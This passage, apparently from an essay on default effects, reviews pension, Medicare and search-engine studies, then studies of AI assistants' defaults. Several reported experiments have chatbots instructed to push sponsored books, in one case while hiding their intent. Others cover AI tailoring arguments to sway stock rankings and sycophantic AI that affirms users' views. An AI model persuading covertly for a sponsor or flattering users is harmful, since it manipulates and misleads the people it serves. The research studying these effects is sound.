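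Choukhmane concluded that the results go against the idea that auto-enrollment creates lasting saving habits. The finding holds in the published 2025 paper. In its online appendix, which uses a smaller sample of 37,120 job changers, participation falls by 12.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.5, and contributions fall by 0.55 percent of pay. Without the adjustment for the sizes of the old and new employers, participation falls by 6.5 points, so the estimate depends a good deal on how one accounts for employer size.

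The appendix also covers people whose new employer had to auto-enroll them. For them, it made practically no difference whether their previous employer had done so. A new default seems to mask any lasting effect of earlier auto-enrollment.

### Why they may have saved less

People who were auto-enrolled in a pension may save less in their next job because they already have some savings, even if they didn't mind being enrolled. Suppose a woman wants 10 percent of a year's pay in her pension by the time she is 30. After two years of auto-enrollment at the legal minimum, she already has 4 percent of a year's pay saved, so she can put off joining the next plan. A colleague with the same goal and no savings has more reason to start now.

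This offsetting is Choukhmane's preferred explanation. British savers can't withdraw pension money early, so, unlike many Americans, they still have it when they change jobs. A simulation of workers who offset this way predicted a drop in participation of about 9.5 points, well within the range of the estimate. The simulation was less accurate on contributions, predicting a fall of only about 0.1 percent of pay.

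I would expect a pot worth half a month's pay to matter less than that to most people.

 Opting in costs effort, though, so even a small pot could tip people who were close to indifferent into putting it off.

People who had been through auto-enrollment knew about the new rule, and some may also have skipped the form because they assumed the new firm would soon enroll them anyway. Choukhmane tested this by separating new employers that were due to start auto-enrolling within a year from those that were not. Where auto-enrollment was not imminent, participation fell by 7.5 points, with a standard error of 5.2, and contributions by only 0.12 percent of pay. Where it was imminent, participation fell by a further 11.6 points and contributions by a further 0.93 percent of pay. All of these estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that some of the drop came from people waiting for the next default.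 If so, auto-enrollment did leave people with a habit of relying on the employer.

The British comparison could also easily miss a mild preference. Both groups had to opt in, so inertia worked against saving in both, and someone whom auto-enrollment had made slightly more favorable to pensions might still never fill in the form. Having to opt in could therefore hide a small positive effect of auto-enrollment, but it can't produce a negative one.

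### An experiment in Afghanistan

In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) avoided the problem of the form by making everyone choose. They worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which gave 949 employees a new savings account they could use by phone. A lottery set the default contribution at 5 percent of salary for half the employees and at zero for the rest. Employees could switch to any rate up to 10 percent by contacting human resources. The lottery also set Roshan's match at zero, 25 or 50 percent of what each employee saved over the six-month trial.

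Roshan told its staff that it had assigned the defaults at random, so they had no reason to take their default as advice. Even so, after two months, 68 percent of those with the 5 percent default were saving, compared with 28 percent of those with the zero default.

When the trial ended, Roshan stopped the matching payments and required all employees to choose whether to keep saving from their salaries. Because the two groups had been randomly assigned and both had to make an active choice, the results directly measure the induced preference, P.

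| Match during the trial | Default effect at two months (D) | Chose to save, 5% default (A1) | Chose to save, zero default (A0) | Induced preference (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 40 points | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| None | 47 points | 50% | 34% | 16 points |
| 25% | 44 points | 46% | 39% | 7 points |
| 50% | 29 points | 56% | 48% | 8 points |

Across the whole group, the induced preference was about a quarter of the default effect. The standard error of the induced preference is 3 points, so a true value between 4 and 16 points fits the data. The differences between the rows may be due to chance, since each of the smaller groups has a standard error of 6 points.

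Of the 161 employees with no match and a zero default, only one signed up in the first two pay periods, yet 34 percent of those who answered at the end chose to save. Some may have changed their minds, and some may have found it awkward to refuse in a face-to-face interview. Even so, the low sign-up rate was a poor guide to how many would save if someone asked them.

Blumenstock and colleagues also asked employees about their attitudes to saving. About 95 percent of both groups agreed that saving was important, so the default had little room to change that. Among employees with the zero default, 64 percent did not feel too financially constrained to save. The 5 percent default raised this share by 7 points, and it raised the share who tried to save every month by a similar amount. The effects on individual answers are shaky after adjusting for the number of questions, but the effects on the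 combined scores for the importance of saving and for financial security hold up.

These answers fit the idea that savers learn from experience. An employee who believes she can't spare 5 percent of her salary, and then gets by without it for six months, learns that she can. The researchers caution that the result doesn't necessarily mean people formed a habit.

Roshan's records continue for another 18 months. Participation fell steeply when the matching payments stopped, but participation and balances both remained higher among employees who had started with the 5 percent default. This later gap is weaker evidence than the active choice itself. Deductions continued automatically once an employee had said yes, so inertia again helped keep people enrolled, and the balances included money from the trial.

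The experiment did not test whether the effect carries over to a new setting. The employer and the account stayed the same throughout, and people may have kept saving because they had come to trust that account. The 10 points measure an induced preference for saving with Roshan, and perhaps for saving in general.

### Danish workers and their employers' contributions

In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2012) used far more data, drawn from the tax records of the whole Danish population between 1995 and 2009. In Denmark, collective agreements usually fix the share of pay that goes into a worker's employer pension, and the worker can't opt out. This compulsory contribution is stronger than a default, but workers can still raise or lower their total saving by changing how much they put into their own pension accounts.

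Very few people used this freedom when they moved to an employer whose contributions were higher by at least 3 percent of pay. Among those who had been saving on their own, employer contributions rose by an average of 5.64 percent of pay, while their own contributions fell by only 0.56 percent. They also didn't run down their other savings much. With total compensation held constant, each extra krone of employer contributions raised total saving by about 0.78 kroner. An extra krone of ordinary pay raised it by about 0.12 kroner.

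People might choose an employer for its pension, which would make these figures misleading. To check, Chetty and colleagues looked at workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs, and so had less choice about moving, and found about the same result. *Mandatory pension savings and long run debt accumulation* notes another limitation, that the method can't measure changes in mortgage borrowing.

 

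Chetty and colleagues did find similar results among renters, though, so this probably doesn't overturn them.

Workers who moved to a less generous employer could have kept their old saving rate by paying more into their own accounts. Most didn't, and their total pension saving fell along with the employer's contribution, which suggests they hadn't come to want the old rate. Overall, at least 85 percent of workers seem to have been passive, leaving their own saving unchanged whatever the employer did. The others tended to be wealthier and older, and were more likely to have studied economics.

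Passive savers had not come to prefer the old rate strongly enough to act on that preference, but they were slow to act on other things too. When the government cut the tax break for one type of pension account in 1999, an estimated 81 percent of the affected savers kept making the same contributions to it, which they had set up themselves. Someone who ignores a tax change of that size might also ignore a gap between what she saves and what she would like to save.

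Another possibility is that many workers had nothing to correct. *Do Employer Pension Contributions Reflect Employee Preferences?* examines the same tax change and finds strong evidence that Danish employers base their contributions on what their employees want. If the new employer's rate suits most of its staff, a new hire who keeps that rate may be content with it.

### Why the results disagree

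| | Britain | Afghanistan | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrangement | Default of 1% of pay, plus 1% from the employer | Default of 5% of pay | Compulsory contribution |
| Exposure | Under five years | Six months | Varied, often several years |
| What people brought with them | Locked-in savings, and perhaps an expectation of enrollment | A belief that they could afford to save, and a little money | Locked-in savings |
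| Later decision | Whether to opt in at a new firm | A required choice, with the same firm and account | Whether to adjust their own saving |
| Result | About 13 points fewer joined | 10 points more chose to save | Most changed nothing |

The form of the later decision probably explains a good part of the disagreement. In Afghanistan, people had to answer. In Britain, a new hire who did nothing saved nothing, and in Denmark, a worker who did nothing kept her own contributions at their old level. A modest rise in willingness to save would show up clearly in Afghanistan but could easily go unseen in Britain and Denmark. Hardly any of the Afghan employees with no match had opted in without being asked, though many said yes when they were later asked.

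This can't explain why British participation fell. Something must have pushed people away from the new plan, and the amount they had already saved is an obvious candidate. Two years at the British minimum would leave a saver with about half a month's pay, which she couldn't spend before retirement. The Afghan default added only about a tenth of a month's pay to the average employee's savings, and she could withdraw the money at any time. The Afghan employees therefore had much less reason to feel that they had already saved enough.

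The Danish evidence makes it less convincing that people save less because they already have larger pension pots. Workers who moved in their late forties or early fifties to an employer that contributed an extra 5 percent of pay had over a quarter of a year's pay in extra wealth by age 60. If larger pots made people cut back, the rise in total saving should have faded over the ten years as the money built up, but it did not. The two results are compatible, because Danish savers had to act to cut back, while British savers only had to leave a form unsigned. Still, they give some reason to suspect that in Britain the expectation of being enrolled mattered more than the size of people's pots.

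The shortest exposure, in Afghanistan, produced the only clear gain, so length of exposure doesn't explain much. What people could learn from the default may matter more. A 5 percent deduction from salary is noticeable, and Roshan sent each employee a monthly message with the amount saved. A 1 percent deduction may be too small for people to learn what they can afford to save. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the Afghan employees may also have had more to learn, since few people in the country saved with a bank.

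The results are consistent with a default making people somewhat more willing to save, but not willing enough to fill in a form at their next job. Although the Afghan experiment covered only one company, it is the best evidence that willingness increases, because it was the only one of these studies to combine random assignment with an active choice.

### A study that could decide it

A better study would randomly assign new employees to a default of zero or 5 percent and follow them to their next employer. There, each person would have to choose a contribution rate after learning whether the new firm planned to auto-enroll anyone. That would remove both the form and the difference in expectations.

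The study would need another group to separate the effect of money from that of belief. This group would have a zero default and receive a locked-in pension payment equal to what the 5 percent group had saved on average. If both groups chose to save less than people with neither the default nor the payment, offsetting would explain the British result. If the 5 percent group chose to save more than the group that got only the payment, the experience of saving would have had an effect beyond that of the money. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, from 40 to 45 percent, would require about 1,500 job changers in each group. A large employer with high turnover could supply them, if the researchers could follow people after they left.

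## Finding out why people stay

A study like that would show whether a default had left a preference behind, but not why people kept the default. Economists have mostly proposed five explanations: switching cost, procrastination, inattention, reading the default as advice, and learning by use. Only the last two give people a new reason to choose the option. The first three can keep people with a default for years without making them want it any more.

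Each of the five reasons raises the stay rate, so the rate alone can't show why people stay. People who stay for different reasons behave differently when the default is removed and they have to choose, when leaving gets easier, or when someone reminds them that they can leave.

### What each explanation predicts

In the invented case, the coding assistant draws charts with Alder unless the user names another library. Suppose a user would have preferred Birch at the start but still uses Alder six months later.

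She may have looked into changing and decided that rewriting a dozen programs wasn't worth it. The work of rewriting them is a switching cost. If the assistant offers to convert them in one click, she switches to Birch. Reminding her that Birch exists makes no difference, because she already knew.

Even a small effort can lead a user to put off changing a default if the effort comes now and the benefit comes later. Economists call giving extra weight to the present "present bias", and a person who has it can plan every week to switch next week. Making the switch easier helps, but a deadline probably helps more, because it removes the option of waiting another week. A reminder may get a few people to switch and leave the rest planning once again to do it later.

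A user who keeps the default through inattention would switch if it occurred to her. A one-click conversion won't help her because she never opens the menu, but a reminder should work well if she reads it.

In all three cases she still wants Birch. If she gets an open list for her next project, with no old programs to convert, she will pick Birch as readily as a similar user who never had Alder. So A1 equals A0, and the induced preference P is zero however high the stay rate was.

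If she instead assumed that the assistant had good reasons for picking Alder, she stays because she believes Alder is a good choice. Neither an easy exit nor a reminder will make her switch, and she will pick Alder from the open list too. But her belief depends on the assistant having had good reasons, so it should disappear if she finds out that the assistant tossed a coin.

The effect of learning by use would remain after that discovery. After six months she knows Alder's commands, or has found that its charts are better than she expected, and neither fact depends on why she started with it. Experience can also put people off, in which case P is negative.

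| Explanation | In an active choice | When leaving gets easier | After a reminder | Induced preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | People pick what they wanted all along | Many leave, especially if the default suits them badly | Little change | None |
| Procrastination | People pick what they wanted all along | Some leave, and more do if there is a deadline | A few leave | None |
| Inattention | People pick what they wanted all along | Little change | Many leave, if they notice the reminder | None |
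| Reading the default as advice | People pick the default while they trust its source | They stay | They stay | Positive |
| Learning by use | People pick the default if they have come to like it | They stay | They stay | Positive or negative |

People can have several of these reasons at once, and one can lead to another. For example, someone who forgets to leave for six months has that time to learn. In the Afghan savings trial, Blumenstock and colleagues attributed most of the default effect to procrastination combined with the mental effort of working out how much to save, because text messages changed few people's choices and help with the calculations changed more. Most pension records contain no such tests, so economists have had to infer the cause from who leaves and when.

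### Where the $250 comes from

In Choukhmane's model, an employee pays a fixed fee to change her contribution rate. He estimated the fee at roughly $250, the amount at which simulated employees stay at the default about as often as real ones do. Earlier, DellaVigna had put the minimum above $1,000, and Bernheim and co-authors had estimated an average of about $2,000. Those sums are hard to believe for filling out a short form.

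The difference comes from how long the employee has to make up for a late start. Suppose she earns $40,000, and her employer adds 50 cents for every dollar she saves, up to 6 percent of pay. A colleague on the same salary who is enrolled by default at 3 percent saves $1,200 a year and gets $600 from the employer. The employee has to opt in, does nothing in her first year, and gets nothing. A researcher who looks only at that year sees her give up $600 and a tax break to avoid some paperwork, and concludes that she must find the paperwork extremely unpleasant.

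In her second year, though, she can save 6 percent and get a $1,200 match, which brings her level with her colleague. A fairly small cost can therefore explain the delay. The earlier estimates were large because they treated the first year's loss as permanent, but the median employee in Choukhmane's data made it up within three years.

Not everyone catches up, and auto-enrollment has its most lasting effect on low earners. The model's explanation is that a $250 fee is a larger share of a small salary.

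The figure is also imprecise. In the published appendix, Choukhmane estimates $235 at baseline for plans with a 3 percent default, and between $175 and $383 under other assumptions about people's patience, their willingness to shift spending over time, and the rules for unemployment benefits. For higher earners in plans with a 6 percent default, he estimates $289 where the employer matched half of what they saved and $99 where it matched all of it. It's hard to see why the same kind of form would be about three times as burdensome at one group of firms as at the other.

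The $250 probably covers much more than the form. Choukhmane includes the effort of getting advice, paying attention and finding the right rate. The figure also includes procrastination, because an employee who keeps putting off a small task behaves just like one who faces a bigger task, and Choukhmane can't distinguish the two in his data. The estimate therefore measures how strong the inertia is but gives little information about what it consists of, so it is almost useless for judging whether a reminder or a simpler form would do more good.

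### Why people leave when the default goes up

The pension records can at least rule out some explanations. In the 101 plans that raised their default contribution rate, some employees dropped out and others moved down to 1 or 2 percent. Choukhmane compared these plans with 245 whose default did not change and found that larger increases drove more people out. Participation fell by about 0.5 percentage points when the default rose by one point, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and by 2.9 points when it rose by four.

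If leaving the default takes effort, we would expect this pattern, because the further the default moves from the low rates some people want, the more of them will find leaving worth the effort.

Anchoring predicts the opposite. An anchor is a number that pulls people's judgments toward it, as a high asking price may raise what a buyer is willing to offer. In Choukhmane's version, employees shift their tastes toward whatever would make the default the right choice. Raising the default from 3 to 6 percent should then make everyone want to save more, so fewer people should end up at 0, 1 or 2 percent.

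He shows that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains, has the same problem. If employees treat the default as their starting point, saving more than the default feels like a cut in pay. When the default rises to 6 percent, rates of 4 and 5 percent no longer feel like losses, so they become more attractive relative to the lowest rates. Loss aversion would therefore also lead fewer people to save very little, but more did.

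This matters for induced preference because anchoring is one way a default could change what people want. It also counts against the idea that employees mostly take the default rate as advice, since advice to save 6 percent should have led people to save more too. But the records show only net figures, so a few employees may have decided to save more while a larger number left.

### Staying when the default does harm

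If people stayed with a default only because leaving takes effort, they would leave once the default became bad enough. Employees at the British company with the 12 percent default roughly fit that description, but many older Americans with subsidized drug insurance do not.

Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, offers prescription cover through private plans, some of which are free to people on low incomes. These members stay in their free plan by default as long as its premium remains below the subsidy limit. If the premium goes above the limit, the default changes, and the program moves them to a randomly chosen free plan unless they object. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) compared people whose plans had premiums just above or just below the limit.

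Almost nobody below the limit changed plans, but 97 percent of those above it did, nearly all of them by doing nothing, even when keeping the old plan would have cost as little as $2 a month. About 99 percent of those who accepted the move were still in the new plan two years later. Nearly everyone had stayed in the old plan too, so researchers could not tell how much people liked either plan from how many stayed in it.

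The program assigned the new plans at random, so some people got a plan that covered few of their drugs. Those with the worst-fitting plans cut their drug consumption by 12.6 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the others. They could have switched at the start of any month, but people in their worst-fitting plan were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than people in their best-fitting one.

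Switching costs can explain this only if they are distributed very oddly across people. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues calculate that about 3 percent of people would need to have no cost and 92 percent a cost of more than $1,040, with hardly anyone in between. They found better evidence against this explanation in the records of people whose plans had closed more than once. If each person had a fixed cost, about 4 percent of them should have chosen a plan on some occasions and accepted the default on others, but 26.5 percent did. The researchers attribute about a third of the variation in attention to lasting differences between people and the rest to passing circumstances, which might include a relative helping with the paperwork one year or a pharmacist mentioning another plan.

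These people had low incomes and were choosing among complicated insurance plans, and some may not have known that another plan would cover their drugs. That is closer to inattention than to a decision that switching wasn't worth the effort. A default can therefore last for years while doing noticeable harm, so researchers will need to intervene to find out whether people like what they have.

### An experiment with search engines

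The most useful experiment so far concerns Google, which handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches and is the default in most browsers. Google maintains that people use it because it is better and that rivals are one click away, while antitrust authorities attribute much of its dominance to the contracts that make it the default. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure how much each explanation contributes.

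In March and April 2024 the team recruited American adults through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Of these, 2,354 installed a desktop or laptop browser extension that recorded which search engine they used from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The main analysis covers the 1,461 who kept the extension to the end, had searched enough beforehand, and clearly had one usual search engine, which was Google for 96 percent of them. According to the trial's registration, Allcott's *Default Effects in Web Search* (2024), the team filed its analysis plan about three weeks before recruiting began.

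The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. They showed a control group how to change its bookmarks, which has nothing to do with search. They asked people in an active-choice group which search engine they wanted as their default, and guided them through setting it. They offered a switch-bonus group money, usually $10, to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to make the same active choice. They offered a default-change group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then gave them no further instructions.

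| Group | Google users analyzed | What they met | Bing's share of searches late in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Nothing relevant | about 1% |
| Active choice | 149 | A required choice at the start | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | 1,059 | Two paid weeks of Bing, then a required choice | 22% |
| Default change | 136 | Two paid days of Bing, then silence | 40% |

These shares count everyone in the group, including people who turned the money down. (The 22 percent leaves out those whose Bing pages the researchers had altered as part of a further test.)

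### What people chose before and after trying Bing

The researchers brought Google users in the active-choice group to the settings page and told them that the decision was theirs. Only 1.2 percent picked Bing. If switching costs or inattention had been stopping many Google users from moving to a search engine they preferred, more would have chosen Bing here. On this evidence alone, Google could argue that its users prefer it and that the default hardly matters.

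The switch-bonus group makes that conclusion much less certain. Of those offered $10, 58 percent switched to Bing for the two weeks. When the money stopped and they had to choose, 33 percent of the switchers kept Bing. In the end, both groups got the same question and the same help, and the main difference between them was two weeks of experience with Bing.

The 33 percent can't be used to estimate how many Google users would come to prefer Bing, because the people who dislike Bing most would tend to refuse the offer. Comparing the whole groups is fairer, and the difference, 22 percent against 2.5 percent, still shows a large effect on preference. Participants were paid to try Bing rather than given it as a default by someone else, but they were not paid for their final choice.

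People's opinions also moved toward Bing. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to +2 (Bing is a lot better), those who accepted the $10 offer started at an average of −1.43 and rose by 0.53. On average, they still thought Google was better, but by about a third less. In a survey at the end of the study, which let people give more than one reason, 66 percent of those who had chosen to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Only 5 percent said they had always wanted to use it.

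Learning by use can mean finding out that Bing is good or getting used to it, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. One hint that link quality wasn't the only reason people stayed is that those who later went back to Google had clicked on Bing's results just as often as those who stayed. The researchers also secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for half of the people offered $10. This lowered their ratings of Bing but reduced Bing's share by only 3.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points, so link quality may matter more than this result suggests.

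A much smaller group started out with Bing. When the researchers asked 32 of them to choose a search engine, 14 percent moved to Google. They paid another 33 to try Google first, and Google's share in that group afterward was 16 percent, about the same as the 18 percent among those who only had to choose. They learned almost nothing from two weeks with Google, presumably because most people already know what it is like. The comparison is weak with so few people, but it suggests that using a search engine changes people's minds when they had misjudged it beforehand, and that use alone doesn't make them like it.

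This complicates the active-choice test. The Google users who picked Google at the start were sincere, but many had little idea what they were turning down, partly because Google had been their default. Asking people to choose removes inertia at that moment, but it doesn't give them the experience they would have had with a different default. To find out what people would choose with that experience, a researcher needs a comparison group that has used the alternative.

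### What happened when nobody asked

In the default-change group, 81 percent took the $10 and switched to Bing for two days. Of these, 66 percent were still using it after one week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months.

The participants all knew how to switch back from Bing, because they had used the settings page themselves a few days earlier. When the researchers surveyed those who had kept Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort. A company that looked only at its usage figures would have counted both groups as satisfied customers.

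These are people's own accounts of why they did nothing, and someone who has never thought about a setting may make up a reason when surveyed. The comparison between groups supports these accounts, though. Bing ended with a higher share among people who had been paid to use it for two days than among those paid for two weeks, and unlike the two-week group, the two-day group was never asked to choose. Part of the gap may exist because the two-day offer was easier to accept, so more people tried Bing. But those extra people were presumably less keen on Bing to begin with, so liking it probably doesn't explain most of their staying.

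### From the groups to the causes

Allcott and colleagues used the gaps between the groups to estimate each cause separately. The gap between the control and active-choice groups mostly reflects switching costs, because few Google users wanted to leave, so inattention kept few of them from switching. The gap between the active-choice and switch-bonus groups reflects learning, and the gap between the switch-bonus and default-change groups reflects inattention. How quickly people in the default-change group left Bing shows how often people pay attention.

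In their model, the estimated switching cost, spread over time, is less than one cent per two weeks. But an estimated 34 percent of users (95 percent confidence interval: 20 to 41 percent) are persistently inattentive and stay with whatever default they have. The others have about an 82 percent chance of reconsidering in any two-week period.

Learning about Bing by using it seems to have only a small effect on how people value it. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would need $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and after trying it, $2.99. That small change can still shift many people because so many are nearly indifferent. Offering just $1 raised Bing's share to 31 percent during the paid weeks. Others felt strongly enough that even at $25, Bing's share was only 74 percent. A default can therefore create a preference in many people who don't care much, while having almost no effect on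 those who do.

The researchers considered whether people reasonably ignore their choice of search engine because little is at stake, and found the opposite of the pattern this explanation predicts. If it were right, the people who ignore the choice should include many who mildly prefer Bing and have never bothered to change, so requiring them to choose should have moved a lot of them. People who strongly prefer Google should have paid attention and gone back to it soon after the two days were up. Instead, the required choice moved almost nobody, and many people stayed with Bing after the default change.

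The estimated switching cost is less than a cent in the search experiment and $250 in the pension plans, partly because working out how much to save is harder than choosing a search engine. But Choukhmane's $250 also includes the effect of inattention, which the search experiment could measure separately because only some people had to choose. Without the active-choice groups, Allcott and colleagues might also have needed a large switching cost to explain why people who preferred Google were still using Bing two months later.

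The word "persistently" may be too strong. The model assumes that one fixed set of people never pays attention, but the study lasted only two months. In the Medicare records, most of the variation in attention came from the same people paying attention at some times and not at others. Some of the 34 percent may not have paid attention yet, and a new computer or an irritating search result might be enough to prompt them.

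### How far the results carry

The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults in general. They take surveys for small sums, so they may respond more to $10 than most people would. They probably also know more about browser settings, so the public could find switching harder. The study excluded phones, and few participants seem to have used computers managed by their employers, where changing a default can be difficult or forbidden. The estimate of inattention depends heavily on the 136 people in the default-change group. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, part of the company that owns Bing, and a fourth had consulted for Google.

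People in the default-change group had agreed to the new default and set it themselves, whereas most users never saw anyone choose theirs. If 42 percent of those who kept Bing forgot or didn't bother to undo a change they were paid to make, people who never noticed their default would probably be even slower to change it.

The experiment has no group that tests whether people read a default as advice. The researchers paid participants to use Bing, and nobody recommended it to them. A study of an assistant's recommendations would need to test this, for instance by telling some users that the assistant had picked its first suggestion at random, much as Roshan told its employees about the lottery. If those users dropped the suggestion more often than users who hadn't been told, the difference would show how much people's decision to stay depended on trust in the assistant.

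## What is known so far about the defaults of AI assistants

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers browsed a catalog of Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the study. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, for an assistant to promote. Most of the shoppers learned about the promotion only afterward.

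Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and showed its recommendations as a row of books to swipe through. For one group, the chatbot put the sponsored books first in the row without changing their descriptions. For three other groups, the researchers also told it to persuade people to choose those books.

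| How people met the sponsored books | Chose one | Above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked high in search | 22.4% | 2.4 points |
| Placed first by the chatbot | 26.8% | 6.8 points |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 41.2 points |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.5 points |
| Chatbot argued for them, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 20.7 points |

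Because the lottery covered a fifth of the catalog, people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. The last column therefore measures a default effect at the moment of choice.

Putting the sponsored books first in the chat raised their share by only 4.4 percentage points compared with search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the chatbot also argued for them, the share rose by another 34 points. Labels and a warning didn't reliably reduce the share, and without them only 22 percent of people noticed any bias.

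Position may still matter a lot in other settings. These shoppers could see the other books in the row and read about each one, but someone whose assistant names a single product, or writes a program around one library, has to look for the alternatives. In real use, assistants also tend to give reasons for their first suggestion, such as why they recommend a particular pair of running shoes. An ordinary recommendation probably falls between placement alone and a chatbot instructed to sell.

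The content of an AI's arguments also affects whether people reconsider their choices. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. When it used general arguments, 35.0 percent of people reconsidered, compared with 59.2 percent when it framed the same evidence around their circumstances and values. Adapting its manner to their personality had no reliable effect. People who got the tailored arguments felt more influenced but didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy, so a provider that tracked only user ratings would probably miss the effect.

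### Keeping the book

Salvi and colleagues also let everyone swap the book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which titles they had promoted and asked again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each group where the chatbot had argued for the promoted books, by 3.2 points where it had only placed them first, and by a negligible 1.2 points in the search group. Since only about a third had kept the book at first, a 5-point fall is a net loss of roughly one keeper in seven, and most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

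Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, and it suggests that people weren't relying entirely on trust in the chatbot. But the drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so learning about the promotion can't fully explain it.

Choosing between the book and a dollar is a poor test of an induced preference, because it doesn't compare the book with other books. A reader whom the chatbot steered from a novel she would have loved to one she merely likes may well keep the second one rather than take the dollar. About two-thirds of participants preferred the dollar, so most of them can't have cared much which title they had. The experiment also lasted only one session, with no later check on whether people had read the book or would pick a similar one from an open list. The results show that people often take a first offer when an assistant argues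 for it, but measuring a stay rate would also require following their later choices.

### What people want after talking to an AI

People can judge a book fairly easily from its description, but it is harder to predict how telling an AI about a bad week will feel, so experience can change their minds more. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to exchange messages with one or the other for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next.

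Shi and colleagues found that 70.1 percent of people who had just talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. They conclude that a short conversation with an AI makes people more willing to choose one again.

But about 68 percent of the AI group had already asked for an AI before the conversation, so their share hardly rose. In the human group, the share fell from about 62 percent to 45.5 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from people who talked to a human stranger and became less keen on AI. They found humans less judgmental than they had expected. The groups started at different levels, perhaps because more people dropped out of the human conversations.

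People who had asked for a human but got an AI afterwards rated its emotional support as highly as the AI's supporters had at the start. They were also more likely to choose an AI next time than similar people who had got the human they asked for. As with Bing, experience seems to change people's minds when they had misjudged an option.

The 25-point gap is also larger than the induced preference P would be, because the comparison group tried a human instead of an AI. The gap therefore includes both the effect of trying an AI and the effect of trying a human.

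### A month of daily conversations

In a longer study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. At the start and end, they asked participants whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with, and separately whether they would choose a human. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent.

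| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points |

The non-personal group used the same assistant every day for the same month but became no more willing to discuss personal matters with it, so familiarity with ChatGPT can't explain the rise in the other two groups. The result also suggests that a habit of asking an assistant about work or recipes doesn't readily carry over to asking it about a marriage.

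Only about 10 percent of conversations in the open-ended group were mainly emotional support, compared with 43 percent in the personal group, but the change was almost as large. A handful of such conversations may be enough to produce the change. People who steer a conversation toward their feelings may instead have already been open to changing their minds, although random assignment should have put similar people in the other groups.

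These are all stated choices, and nobody recorded whether participants turned to friends less often. Someone who chooses AI in a survey may still call a friend when something goes wrong. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so the change could have faded soon afterward. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, mostly because the others had missed surveys or daily conversations. Those who stayed probably liked talking to ChatGPT more than those who gave up did.

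The participants had also agreed to talk to an AI, so the study shows the effects that use can have, regardless of what leads to it. A default could lead to the same use, for instance if an assistant asked unprompted how a user was feeling, but the default would also reach people who would never have signed up for such a study.

An assistant's default manner can affect whom people are inclined to ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week randomized study of 1,364 people. Some discussed personal problems with an AI that affirmed their views, while others talked to a neutral AI, a challenging one or none. Compared with the neutral AI, the affirming one slightly narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family,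 by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles, unlabeled and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the affirming AI. Their choice was better informed than that of Google users who had not yet tried Bing. If a provider made an affirming style the default, many of the users who kept it might therefore be people who would still prefer it after trying the alternatives. But in the three-week study, people with the affirming AI became slightly less satisfied with their conversations with other people, which is a reason for a provider to hesitate.

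### When a coding agent repeats a default

Pension savers keep a default by doing nothing, but people who use an AI assistant may also keep a default because the assistant keeps choosing it. The clearest evidence comes from coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave four agents from two companies small programming jobs that they could do in either of two ways, both of which passed the same tests. For example, a program that reports on a task might give the task's ID as a number or as text. When the project contained no similar code, all four agents had the same default for each of six such choices, and they followed it in 359 of 360 runs.

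The researchers then filled the project with code that did the opposite and asked the agents to follow its conventions. The agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs, even though their default had looked almost fixed before.

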